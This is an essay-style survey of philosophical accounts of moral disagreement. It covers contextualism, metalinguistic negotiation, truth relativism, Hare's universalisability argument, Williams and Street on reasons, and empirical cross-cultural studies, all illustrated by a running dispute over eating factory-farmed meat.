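They may disagree in attitude, as Stevenson thought. Ana's claim is literally about suffering, but in making it she also conveys that she is against eating the meat. Ben is not against it. Harman, David Wong and Finlay have defended accounts of this kind. Finlay calls his version "quasi-expressivist". Unlike expressivists, he thinks that "wrong" has a descriptive meaning, and that Ana conveys her disapproval through what people can infer from her use of the word. He can therefore explain valid moral inferences in terms of truth,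 as subjectivists do. Unlike Stevenson, he does not require Ana to want to change Ben's attitude.

Plunkett and Sundell suggest that many evaluative disputes are metalinguistic negotiations, in which speakers use a word in rival ways to settle how it should be used. Suppose Oscar and Callie have tasted the chili they are cooking together and agree about its flavour. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it is not spicy at all. Each speaks truly by his or her own threshold for "spicy", but they are also negotiating what the threshold should be. The threshold matters because they are likely to stop adding spice once they agree that the chili is spicy.

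Ana and Ben could similarly be negotiating which property "wrong" should pick out. They have reason to care, since people blame others for acts they call wrong and try to prevent those acts. The missionary and the cannibals could be negotiating who should receive the praise that goes with "good". Plunkett and Sundell acknowledge, though, that basic evaluative words such as "good" may be the hardest to explain on their account.

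### Acts, words and languages

Ana and Ben would probably say they are arguing about eating meat, not about the word "wrong". Finlay thinks the most general problem with the metalinguistic account is that it misidentifies what people disagree about.

Plunkett and Sundell reply that the topic of an argument can differ from people's reasons for having it. A couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they need to decide which car to buy. Ana and Ben might argue about how to use "wrong" because they disagree about how to treat pigs. Plunkett and Sundell also doubt that ordinary speakers have reliable intuitions about whether they are debating an act or the best concept for judging it.

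But people can disagree about what someone should say without disagreeing about the act being discussed. In an example of Finlay's, a politician says that undocumented immigrants ought to be rounded up. One of his opponents wants him to keep talking that way, because it alienates reasonable voters. Another wants him to stop, because it raises racial tension. They disagree about how he should talk, but they may agree about whether anyone ought to be rounded up.

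Finlay adds that people often cannot tell whether a moral dispute comes from different standards or from different beliefs about what those standards require. Ben may reject Ana's conclusion because he does not count animal suffering, or because he thinks farmed pigs suffer very little. On the metalinguistic account, they would be arguing about a word in the first case and about pigs in the second, often without knowing which. On Finlay's account, they have the same conflict of attitudes in both cases.

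Moral disagreements can also exist between people who share no language and never meet. Suppose Ben speaks only Finnish, has never heard of Ana, and writes in his diary that there is nothing wrong with eating farmed meat. Ana and Ben still seem to disagree, but they have no common word to negotiate over. Plunkett and Sundell answer that each may have a view about which concept should guide how people treat one another and what they hold one another responsible for. These views conflict before anyone speaks. If Ana and Ben met and found a translator, they could express the conflict by negotiating over a word.

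On this answer, the disagreement is about which standard people should use to guide their lives, so it is much less about language. Silk (2019), in *Normative Language in Context*, likewise describes conversations in which speakers use words such as "must" to manage an evolving system of norms. But Finlay argues that disagreeing over a standard is not the same as disagreeing over an act. Suppose Immanuel says that one ought to tell the truth even to an axe-wielding murderer. Jeremy, a utilitarian, says only that magistrates ought sometimes to convict innocent people for the greater good. Jeremy rejects Immanuel's standard, but that alone does not mean he disagrees with him about telling murderers the truth. He might even believe, mistakenly, that his own standard requires it.

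People with different standards can also agree. Suppose Ana and Ben learn that the farm supplying their cabin breeds infections that kill people. Farmed meat falls to the bottom of Ben's ranking too, and both now say, "We must not eat farmed meat." They seem to agree, although they mean different things and still favour different standards. Finlay calls this the problem of lost agreement. He can say that Ana and Ben are both against eating the meat. If moral disagreement were simply disagreement about which standard to adopt, they would still disagree.

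A defender of the metalinguistic account could say that Ana and Ben both favour adopting *some* standard that forbids farmed meat. But Finlay thinks this threatens to reduce their claim to the trivial one that farmed meat is forbidden by a standard that forbids it. It is simpler to say that they agree in their attitudes towards eating it. Finlay accepts that people often negotiate over moral words, but denies that this is the disagreement contextualists seemed unable to explain. His case is strong, because Ana and Ben can agree about an act without agreeing about the word, and could still disagree about an act if they had no word in common.

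His own account, which treats moral disagreement as a conflict of attitudes, has a different difficulty. It must explain why Ben can say "That's false" when Ana calls eating meat wrong. If two friends are deciding where to eat and one says, "I like Mexican", it is absurd for the other to reply, "That's false, I like Thai", even though their preferences conflict.

Finlay's main answer is that people do not notice that moral words change their reference. Everyone knows that "I" refers to different people, but contextualism about "wrong" is controversial even among philosophers. People often do use "wrong" to dispute the same proposition, and because they cannot easily tell when they are not doing so, they treat all such disputes alike. This is plausible, and experiments suggest that people are less willing to call a moral claim false when the speakers clearly have different standards. But Finlay's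 answer implies that Ben is mistaken about his own words, since he called Ana's claim false when what she literally said was true.

### What makes one use of "wrong" better

If Ana and Ben are negotiating over "wrong", they need some reason to prefer one use to another. Otherwise the more stubborn one might win without the better case. Plunkett and Sundell think that a word's role in people's lives can supply such reasons. For example, a biologist may use "fruit" to include tomatoes, while a chef does not. In a biology class, the biologist's use is better because it groups things that belong together in nature.

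People use the word "torture" in making moral and legal decisions about how to treat prisoners. The United Nations has defined it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant bodily function. People using these different definitions might disagree about whether waterboarding is torture even if they agree on what it involves. Plunkett and Sundell think such people can still have a substantive argument about which definition is better for deciding what may be done to prisoners.

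Saying that one use of a word is better than another requires a standard. In the biology class, the structure of plants helps to settle which use is better. When Ana says that people ought to use "wrong" for acts that cause avoidable suffering, her "ought" needs a standard too. If that standard again depends on the speaker, Ben can truly say that people ought to use "wrong" for harm to persons, and the disagreement is lost again. Finlay points out that treating this second dispute as another negotiation starts a regress, and that if a different account works here, contextualists could have used it for the original dispute. Plunkett and Sundell's analysis is compatible with objective facts about which concepts people should use, but a subjectivist cannot appeal to such facts.

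Rast raises a related objection in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*. He thinks some disputes about value are metalinguistic, but that basing the best use of a word on its existing social role gets the justification backwards. Suppose people in Ben's society have only ever used "wrong" to regulate how persons treat one another. Ana could accept this as history and still think they should also have used it to regulate how persons treat animals.

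Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that a negotiation over a word may be settled for reasons that have nothing to do with the value in dispute. She imagines a sexist and ignorant art critic who has always refused to praise a painter whose work is exceptional. After the painter seduces him, he calls her painting beautiful. His new use of the word suits his interests, but he is not responding to the painting's aesthetic qualities. Marques concludes that a metalinguistic negotiation is not sufficient for a dispute about aesthetic value. Likewise, Ana and Ben might agree to stop calling their host's pork "wrong" because they want a pleasant evening, without settling whether to eat it.

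Marques also argues that disagreement does not require negotiation. Two people who agree about all of a painting's formal features can disagree about its beauty without talking to each other or wanting to coordinate their use of "beautiful". She is arguing against Tim Sundell's later claim that disputes about taste and beauty are metalinguistic, and she only conjectures that her conclusion extends to other kinds of value. Plunkett and Sundell's answer about concepts also applies to people who never meet. The art critic is a harder case for them. They can say that he ignores the proper role of "beautiful", but they then need to say which reasons belong to that role, and they cannot work that out from the fact that people are negotiating.

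The philosopher Katharina Sodoma thinks relativists should nevertheless adopt the metalinguistic account, because it explains why disagreement between communities can give people a reason to reconsider their views. Suppose some friends are splitting a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates that each owes $43 while another gets $45. Both should check their sums. By contrast, someone who likes liquorice has no reason to reconsider when she meets someone who doesn't. Sodoma thinks moral disagreement between communities falls between these two cases.

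She argues that other relativist accounts make moral disagreement too much like the disagreement over liquorice. According to truth relativism, a moral proposition can be true by one community's standard and false by another's, so neither community need be mistaken. If the communities merely have conflicting attitudes, and no attitude is more correct than any other, neither is mistaken. In either case, learning about the other community's view gives nobody a reason to think they are mistaken.

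On the metalinguistic account, both communities may speak truly, but one may still be making a mistake because its standard is less suited to the function of the word "wrong". A community that learns of a rival standard therefore has some reason to reconsider its own. Sodoma allows that two standards might serve the function equally well, in which case neither community is mistaken. But she has to give up the idea that all moral codes are equally valid. She thinks relativists such as Wong and Velleman can accept this, because they already hold that moral systems have a common function.

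Finlay could reply that Ana has a reason to reconsider on his account too. She often cannot tell whether Ben has a different standard or has noticed a fact she missed, so their disagreement is a reason to check her facts. But Sodoma wants to explain why Ana would have a reason to reconsider her standard even after the facts were settled, and this reply does not explain that.

Whether Sodoma's account provides such a reason depends on the function of "wrong". If the function is to help people live together, Ben's standard may serve it as well as Ana's, however much the pigs suffer. If it is to protect any creature that can suffer, Ana's standard serves it better, but Ben can object that she has assumed her own standard in defining the function.

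## Can both sides of a moral disagreement be right?

Contextualists cannot account for the disagreement between Ana and Ben because they think each asserts a different proposition. Truth relativists think Ana accepts and Ben rejects the same proposition, that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. They hold that it is true as assessed by Ana's standard and false as assessed by Ben's. Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* and John MacFarlane's *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) develop rival versions of this view. Most of their examples concern taste and humour, though Kölbel lists moral value among the topics the view might cover.

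The idea that truth can vary in this way has familiar parallels. Whether it is true that Mars has two moons depends on which possible world we are considering. Some philosophers also think that the proposition that Joe is sitting can be true at 2 p.m. and false at 3 p.m. Truth relativists add moral standards to the things on which truth can depend. Ana does not mention her standard when she calls eating the meat wrong, just as someone who says that Joe is sitting need not mention the time.

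### The case for faultless disagreement

In a faultless disagreement, neither side has made a mistake. Kölbel imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, while Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully about them. It seems that each may have the view she ought to have and would be making a mistake if she switched. A relativist can say the same of Ana and Ben if they know all the facts about pig farms and have worked out what their standards imply.

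Kölbel also sets out a short argument that no disagreement is faultless. Applied to Ana and Ben, it runs as follows.

1. Ana believes that eating the meat is wrong, and Ben believes that it is not.
2. If it is wrong, Ben believes something untrue.
3. If it is not wrong, Ana believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. Therefore, either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

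Objectivists accept the conclusion. Contextualists deny step 1, since they think Ben does not reject what Ana accepts. Expressivists may say that moral judgements are neither true nor false, but Kölbel doubts that this helps them. If they allow moral judgements to have logical relations, they should also accept that it is a mistake to judge an act wrong if it is not wrong. The argument then works without the word "true".

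Kölbel revises step 4 so that a belief is mistaken if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. A perspective assigns truth or falsity to propositions, and each person has the one that is appropriate for her. If Ana's standard fixes her perspective on moral questions and Ben's fixes his, neither need have made a mistake. People can still make mistakes, as in another of Kölbel's examples, where Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like.

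Objectivists can also call some disagreements faultless, in a weaker sense. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu 2020) argues that in some of these cases one side must believe something false, but both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* offers a similar account to moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. For example, two careful detectives with different evidence might name different culprits, and the one who was wrong would not be at fault.

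Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone could be fully informed, reason flawlessly and still have a false belief about which painter is better. The detectives' disagreement is not puzzling in this way, because more evidence could correct the one who is wrong. But Ben knows every fact about the farms and has reasoned consistently, so an objectivist who thinks he is wrong must say what he has missed. She may answer that he fails to see that the pigs' suffering matters, but then she does not think he is faultless.

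### Why one proposition is not enough

MacFarlane uses an example to show that two people do not necessarily disagree when one accepts a proposition and the other rejects it. Suppose one person asserts at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and another denies it at 3 p.m. If the truth of that proposition can change with time, the second person has rejected the same proposition that the first accepted. But they do not disagree, since Joe may have stood up at 2:30.

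Someone who denies at 3 p.m. that Joe is sitting can call that proposition false without finding fault with the person who asserted it at 2 p.m. Ana and Ben may be in the same position. If her belief has to be true only by her standard, and his only by his, both can succeed. Ben can then say that what Ana believes is false, and be right by his standard, without finding fault with her for believing it.

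MacFarlane therefore requires that conflicting attitudes *cannot* both be accurate. Accepting a proposition is accurate if the proposition is true in the circumstances that matter for assessing the acceptance, and rejecting it is accurate if it is false in the circumstances that matter for assessing the rejection. It isn't enough that one of the attitudes happens to be inaccurate. If Joe sat all afternoon, the denial at 3 p.m. was inaccurate, but it still did not conflict with the assertion at 2 p.m. MacFarlane admits that his condition has counterexamples, and uses it because he has no better one.

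To show that Ana and Ben meet the condition, he distinguishes the context of use, in which someone makes a claim, from the context of assessment, from which someone judges it. On a view like Kölbel's, whether a claim is accurate depends on the speaker's standard, which belongs to the context of use. Ana's claim and Ben's denial are therefore both accurate, whoever judges them. On MacFarlane's view, the standard comes from the context of assessment.

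| | Assessed by Ana's standard | Assessed by Ben's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's claim that eating the meat is wrong | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Ben's denial | Inaccurate | Accurate |

No column contains two accurate entries, and neither would a column for a third person. Anyone who assesses the dispute must therefore find one side inaccurate. MacFarlane concludes that Ana and Ben disagree, unlike the two people who spoke about Joe.

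### Taking back an old claim

Suppose that Ana calls eating the meat wrong in March and adopts Ben's standard in June. Neither contextualism nor a view like Kölbel's requires her to take back her March claim. A contextualist will say that the claim was true and still is, because in March her word "wrong" referred to the property of causing avoidable suffering. On a view like Kölbel's, the proposition she asserted is false by her new standard, but her assertion remains accurate because she made it under the old one.

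MacFarlane thinks she does. In *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* (2021), a reply to a book by Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva, he proposes two norms. People ought to assert only what is accurate as assessed from their current context, and they ought to retract earlier assertions that are not. Ana obeyed the first norm in March, so she did nothing improper then. In June, the second norm requires her to withdraw her claim. Ben's disagreement in March did not require her to withdraw it, because her claim was then accurate as assessed from her own context.

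This fits how people talk about their former opinions. At ten, MacFarlane used to say that fish sticks were delicious. He now says they are not, and thinks he disagrees with his younger self. He does not say that the boy was right about what was delicious at the time.

But the retraction norm applies regardless of why Ana's standard changed. An argument might have persuaded her, or she might have married a pig farmer and wanted to avoid conflict. If she returned to her old standard in August, she would have to retract whatever she had asserted under the new one. MacFarlane can explain why people withdraw moral claims, but on his account withdrawing a claim is not evidence that they have learned anything.

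Moruzzi (2018), in *Truth relativism and Evans' challenge*, argues that MacFarlane's view leaves it unclear how people should behave to achieve the goal of an assertion. The challenge goes back to Gareth Evans, who doubted that anyone could make sense of relative correctness. MacFarlane's norms determine what Ana may assert today, but they are less helpful if she expects her standard to change, because she may then assert something she foresees having to retract.

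### How much disagreement is left

MacFarlane accepts that something is missing from disputes of this kind. Two people who disagree about the age of the earth cannot both be accurate, even when each is assessed from his or her own context, whereas Ana and Ben can. He regards this as a strength of his account of taste, since people settle disputes about the earth by finding new facts and disputes about taste by cultivating their tastes. It is less obviously a strength in ethics, where Ana thinks Ben is wrong about the pigs and that cultivating his taste is irrelevant. Kölbel's relativism allows both sides to be faultless, which Micah Dugas argues conflicts with our intuitive understanding of disagreement, even about what is tasty.

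According to Suikkanen, truth relativists also have trouble explaining what Ana and Ben believe, because they have trouble saying what property wrongness is. If it were a relation to somebody's standard, their view would collapse into contextualism. If it were a natural property that the act had regardless of anyone's standard, whether the act had it could not vary with the assessor. A third option is a special, non-natural moral property, but relativists generally want to avoid those.

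Suikkanen thinks truth relativists' best option is to treat a moral belief as a way of locating oneself, like finding the "you are here" arrow on a map. By believing that eating the meat is wrong, Ana places herself among the people whose standards forbid it, while Ben places himself among those whose standards permit it. Both have located themselves correctly, so their disagreement seems to have disappeared again. In *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, Dreier (2009) likewise argues that the alternatives to contextualism do not solve the problem as promised. A truth relativist could say that Ana and Ben still have conflicting attitudes towards eating the meat, but contextualists can say that too, so truth relativism would lose its main advantage over contextualism.

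### Boghossian's objection

Paul Boghossian thinks that relative truths are not normative, meaning that nothing follows from them about what anyone should do. Suppose that nothing is simply wrong, and that Ana can say only that eating the meat is wrong according to her standard. She has then described what her standard implies, but has not condemned anything. Ben can agree with her and still eat the meat, just as an atheist can agree that Jewish law forbids pork and still order bacon.

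This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that "according to my standard" is part of what Ana asserts, but truth relativists deny that it is. They think she asserts that eating the meat is wrong, which Ben cannot accept without changing his mind. On their view, her standard matters only when someone assesses the assertion.

In *Three Kinds of Relativism*, Boghossian also argues against relative truth itself. If Ana may judge that eating the meat is wrong, she may also judge that this claim is *true*. She must then judge that Ben's denial is false, and that anyone who believes something false is making a mistake. So Ana cannot regard their disagreement as faultless, and by the same reasoning neither can Ben.

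MacFarlane can answer by separating two senses in which Ben might be correct. Ben obeyed the norms for assertion, and Ana can admit this because whether he did so does not vary with the assessor. But his denial is inaccurate as assessed from her context, so she should still say that he is wrong. Baghramian and Coliva object that relativism was supposed to let each side recognise that the other is equally right. MacFarlane replies that disagreeing with someone requires thinking they are wrong.

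His reply is convincing, but it limits what a relativist can say. Ana can say that she and Ben are each right by their own standards, but not that both are right without qualification, because she has to use a standard to assess the meat-eating itself, and hers condemns it.

Boghossian's deeper worry is why Ana should follow her own standard if she thinks it is no more correct than Ben's. She might say that everyone ought to follow their own standard, but Boghossian (2020) points out that relativists who say this accept at least one absolute moral truth. If they accept none, he thinks their view is indistinguishable from nihilism.

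A relativist can reply that Ana does not need a further truth that she should follow her standard. Having that standard already involves being moved to avoid certain acts and to blame people who do them, whereas a nihilist thinks that nothing is wrong even by the standard she uses. This distinguishes relativism from nihilism, but it does not give Ana's standard any authority over Ben. If a normative truth must give everyone a reason, whatever standard they accept, then relative truths are not normative. Relativists deny that such truths exist, so Boghossian has identified a drawback of their view without showing that it is incoherent.

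### Why argue?

The philosopher Huw Price, whom Kölbel discusses, thinks that disagreement motivates discussion because people take it as a sign that someone is mistaken. In discussion, they share what they know and catch each other's errors. They would lose these benefits if nobody took disagreement that way. Kölbel agrees, but thinks some subjects should be exceptions. Believing that sardines are tasty goes with being moved to eat them, and people's palates differ, so it would be crazy to insist that everyone agree. This argument is weaker for morality, because Ana's belief moves her to blame Ben as well as to avoid meat, and Ben has to live with the blame.

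On MacFarlane's account of relative truth, someone who asserts a claim commits to defending it against challenges. Ben may challenge Ana's claim because it is inaccurate as assessed from his context, and she may defend it by showing that it is accurate as assessed from hers. Each succeeds as assessed from their own context, so the exchange can continue, as MacFarlane puts it, "until the game gets boring". Ana and Ben would still disagree if they stopped arguing, just as MacFarlane still disagrees with a neighbour who denies that people are changing the climate, even though he has given up arguing the point.

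MacFarlane asks why anyone would play such a game. He imagines a world without words like "delicious" and "funny", where people say only that foods taste good to them and that jokes amuse them. That world would have much less controversy. But he suggests that controversy may be useful, because people benefit from sharing tastes and senses of humour, and the discomfort of disputes pushes them towards doing so.

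A relativist could extend this explanation to morality, since people who share a standard find it easier to live together. But it does not yet give Ben a reason to accept Ana's view. Suppose they share a kitchen and quarrel about meat every evening. The quarrels would stop if Ben adopted Ana's standard, if Ana adopted Ben's, or if a hypnotist made them both indifferent to meat. Their discomfort gives them a motive, and perhaps a good reason, to agree, but it does not favour any of these outcomes, and it has nothing to do with the suffering of the pigs. Sodoma would add that some standards may serve the function of morality better than others, but that is a different kind of reason. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* concludes similarly that, for beliefs in general, a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its view.

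MacFarlane also points out that people can change one another's tastes by drawing attention to features of a thing and making comparisons. Ana could show Ben a sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in, and ask him to imagine a dog kept that way. This seems more like giving a reason, because she is directing his attention to the pigs. The sow's distress is a reason not to eat the meat by Ana's standard, but not by Ben's present one. If he comes to share her standard, he will think it was a reason all along.

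## How far can facts and consistency take a moral argument?

Ana can also argue from what Ben already accepts. She can point out a fact that matters by his standard, or show that two of his opinions conflict. Subjectivists and relativists can endorse this kind of criticism because it assumes no standard that binds everyone.

### Facts and contradictions

Suppose Ben thinks that pigs are not persons because a person must be able to remember its past and look ahead to its future, and he assumes that pigs can do neither. His assumption is factual rather than moral. If experiments showed that pigs could do both, Ben's own standard would protect them.

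Stevenson counted corrections like this among his rational methods because they can change attitudes. *Moral Arguments* (Foot, 1958) objected that on Stevenson's account an argument may be ineffective but can never be wrong. Foot thought R. M. Hare avoided this by treating a moral argument as an ordinary syllogism, so that Ben makes a logical mistake if he accepts the premises and denies the conclusion.

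Ana can also look for contradictions. Last year Ben said that a neighbour had acted wrongly in kicking a stray dog. No person was hurt, so by Ben's standard the kick was not wrong. To be consistent, he must withdraw his judgement of the neighbour, change his standard, or show that the kick harmed a person after all. Any of these would remove the contradiction, so pointing it out does not establish which he should choose.

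Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement takes on commitments about other cases. On his view, as *Moral Argument* (Bennett, 1960) states it, a judgement is moral only if the speaker accepts some universal principle that, combined with the facts, entails it. *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) illustrates a related point with Hare's example of two paintings. The paintings may differ only in that one is signed, but it makes no sense to say that they differ only in that one is good. So if Ben thinks it is wrong to hurt the dog but not the pig, he needs to find some other difference between the animals.

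Differences are easy to find. People keep dogs as companions, so Ben could adopt the principle that it is wrong to hurt any animal of a kind that people keep as pets. Hare distinguished universal principles, which mention no individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide range of cases. Ben's new principle is narrow, but it is universal. Ana may complain that he made it up to escape her argument, but he has not contradicted himself.

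### Testing a principle against cases

One party to a moral argument can put more pressure on the other by asking what his principles imply in other cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used "reflective equilibrium" to mean the state in which a person's principles fit her judgements about particular cases. She reaches it by revising whichever she is less sure of, and any principle or judgement can be revised.

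Ben is sure that it is wrong to hurt a newborn baby, although a newborn cannot look ahead, so he changes his principle to protect all human beings. Ana then describes a visitor from another planet who talks, makes plans and is afraid of dying. Ben thinks it would be wrong to eat the visitor, so he adds any creature that can remember and look ahead. His principle now fits the cases, but it has become a list. He may come to think that the capacity to suffer explains his judgements about babies, visitors and stray dogs more simply, which would bring him much closer to Ana's view. Or he may keep the list because he is more confident that eating bacon is acceptable than that a simpler principle is better.

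Ben can test Ana in the same way. If avoidable suffering is what matters, he asks, should people stop wolves from killing deer, supposing they could do it without side effects? Ana finds this absurd and decides that her standard forbids only the suffering that people cause. She then has to explain why the deer's suffering matters less when a wolf causes it.

People who start from different convictions may end up with different standards, each in reflective equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, Hare considered the appeal to intuitions a philosophical sin because it leads to relativism. That will not worry a relativist, who can value the method for exposing principles that people would not accept once they saw the consequences. But it is also hard to know when someone has finished applying the method. Tersman notes that descriptions of it are vague,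 which makes it difficult to tell whether anybody has applied it competently.

### Trading places

Hare hoped to do better by appealing only to the logic of moral words. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. A does not pay, and B considers what to do. Hare's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* presents it, can be set out in steps.

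1. B is inclined to say, "I ought to put A into prison."
2. Moral judgements are universalisable: whoever makes one must judge all relevantly similar cases alike, whoever occupies which position. So B must accept that any creditor ought to imprison his debtor if there is no other way to collect the debt.
3. B stands to C as A stands to B. So B must accept that C ought to put him into prison.
4. Moral judgements are also prescriptive: to accept sincerely that something ought to happen is to prescribe that it happen. So B must be willing to say, "Let C put me into prison."
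5. B is not willing to say this, because prison would frustrate his own interests.
6. B therefore cannot sincerely say that he ought to put A into prison.

Hare thought that the argument would work even if B owed nothing, since B's principle would still commit him to "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation." B probably couldn't say that honestly either.

The argument uses no moral premise that B could reject. It needs only the logic of "ought", the facts about debts and prisons, B's own inclinations, and his ability to imagine himself in A's place. It also builds on a test many people already accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism notes that versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in some traditional Buddhist texts.

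But B can escape by giving up the word "ought". If he says only "I *will* put A into prison", he has made no moral judgement that Hare can hold him to. Hare accepted this. He thought people are free not to make moral judgements, and that this is why no statement of fact entails an "ought".

Ana can put Hare's question to Ben: would he accept his principle if he were the pig? Ben may object that he could not possibly be a pig. Hare had few worries of this kind, and was even willing to suppose that he might be a stove. He thought the supposition was idle in that case only because he could not care what happened to him if he were a stove. A pig in a crate does care, so Ben would have to prescribe that farmers confine him too. (Hare became a near-vegetarian, but he said that gardening had more to do with it than argument.)

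### The fanatic

Some people would accept the reversal. B might be so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that he is willing to go to prison himself. Hare called such a person a fanatic. *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book, considers a fascist who overrides other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal. Hare uses a dispute between this fascist and a liberal to show the scope and limits of moral reasoning. An extreme example is a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and who, on learning that he is Jewish, asks to be killed with them.

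Hare did not think many people were fanatics. In a public lecture at Canterbury University, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Ideas Endangering Peace*, he contrasted the fanatic with the nationalist, who disregards the interests of every country but his own. The nationalist relies on often trivial differences between countries, so the role-reversal argument can embarrass him if he is prepared to think. The fanatic pursues his ideal at the expense of everyone's interests, including his own, so he has already allowed for the case in which he is the victim.

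Hare later tried to close this escape. From 1972 he argued that an ideal is in practice one more preference about how things should go, and that its moral weight depends on how many people have it and how strongly. To judge what ought to be done, B must imagine himself in everyone's position in turn and give their preferences the same weight as his own. If the debtors' wish to stay out of prison is stronger overall than the wish to see debtors suffer, B cannot prescribe prison. On this view, a fanatic who lets his ideal override the stronger desires of others is being egoistic. The result is a form of utilitarianism that tells people to satisfy preferences as far as possible.

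Many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" could support so strong a conclusion. The fanatic thinks that his ideal is correct, not that it is a preference to be added to everybody else's, and he does not seem to misuse "ought" when he says so. Coetzee also objects to the step where B must treat the debtor's desires as his own, because B may know exactly how badly A wants to avoid prison without acquiring any such desire himself. Hare's early argument, which relies on what B is actually willing to prescribe, is more convincing than the later one, but it works only on people who would mind being treated the same way.

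### Reasons and existing motives

Bernard Williams, one of Hare's pupils, thought that all reasons for action depend on a person's own motives in this way. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motives.

Williams gave the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it contains petrol. If the man mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it, his belief would explain why, but Williams thought he had no reason to drink it, because his desire to do so depends on a false belief. The man does have a reason to leave the bottle alone without knowing it, since he wants to stay alive. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, and others can correct them.

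Williams counted a person's loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation among her existing motives, along with her desires. On his view, deliberation includes working out how to get what one wants, finding a way to combine several aims, deciding which of them matters most, and imagining an outcome vividly enough to lose an old desire or acquire a new one. So Ben may have a reason to give up factory-farmed meat that neither he nor Ana has yet found. He is fond of dogs, and he might be unable to eat pork if he thought clearly about what pigs and dogs have in common.

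But deliberation may not lead from a person's existing motives to better behavior. Williams later described a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. Other people can call him selfish and brutal, and say that it would be better if he were nicer to her. If nothing in his motives would lead him to be nicer, however well he deliberated, Williams thought he had no reason to be, and that insisting otherwise was mostly bluff.

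Christine Korsgaard replied in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that this conclusion depends on what sound deliberation can achieve. Suppose Kant was right that anyone who reasons well enough will come to respect other people, whatever they wanted at the start. The brutal husband would then have a reason to be nicer to his wife, even under Williams's condition. Williams had assumed that reasoning could not do this. Korsgaard did not show in that paper that it could, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks sound reasoning can lead from every possible set of motives to the same moral conclusions.

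### A coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. This Caligula knows all the facts, reasons perfectly, and has no conflicting attitudes. He would even want to be made to suffer himself if he traded places with his victims. If Ana argued with him, she would find no factual error or contradiction to point out.

Sharon Street accepts in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this Caligula makes no mistake. She thinks people have reason to do whatever follows from their own values, given the facts, and that there are no further truths about reasons that those values must match. Torture follows from Caligula's values, so on her view he has reason to torture people.

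Street tries to make this easier to accept. She thinks readers tend to picture an ordinary cruel man, perhaps the historical emperor, who would also have wanted friendship, safety and admiration. Such a man very probably had reasons of his own to stop. The coherent Caligula wants none of these things and would be more like an alien than a human being. Saying that he makes no mistake also doesn't mean approving of him or leaving him alone, because other people have excellent reasons, given their own values, to lock him up.

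Objectivists reply that a coherent view can still be mistaken. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may be perfectly consistent and all false. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who did not care about it after full reflection. Likewise, an objectivist can say that a child's agony is a reason not to torture her and that Caligula fails to see that reason.

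The comparison works only if there is something for values to get right, as there is for beliefs about conspiracies. Street denies this, so the comparison will not persuade her. Objectivists also have to say what Caligula has missed, as they do with a fully informed Ben. William Tolhurst raised a similar question in 1987, in an argument that Tersman discusses. Tolhurst thought that for any moral claim a person accepts, someone else could share all her non-moral beliefs, reason equally well and still reject the claim. He concluded that no moral belief is justified if moral beliefs are supposed to represent objective facts. He suggested that the best way out was to posit a special ability to detect moral truth, but objectivists would then have to explain how it works.

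Neither objectivists nor Street can offer Caligula an argument he would accept. Objectivists can still say, as most people want to, that he is wrong and not just dangerous. Street has less to explain, but she must give up the belief that a perfectly coherent torturer is making a mistake. Anyone more certain of that belief than of any theory of reasons has some ground for preferring objectivism.

### Do moral differences survive shared facts?

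Real people are never fully informed or fully consistent. Tersman calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best circumstances that human inquirers could hope for. Philosophers have seldom investigated empirically how many actual disagreements are radical.

For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about their moral opinions. He learned that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering. He found none, and concluded that his informants and white Americans had different basic attitudes to the suffering of animals.

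If Brandt was right, Ana and Ben could agree on every fact about pigs and still have their moral disagreement. But it is hard to show that two groups have the same factual beliefs, because they may differ on something the interviewer never thought to ask about. Michele Moody-Adams argued in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that Brandt had not shown that the Hopi and their critics understood the children's play in the same way.

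The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied why some kinds of violence in the United States are more common among white southerners than among white northerners. They attributed the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding societies, such as parts of Scotland, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves.

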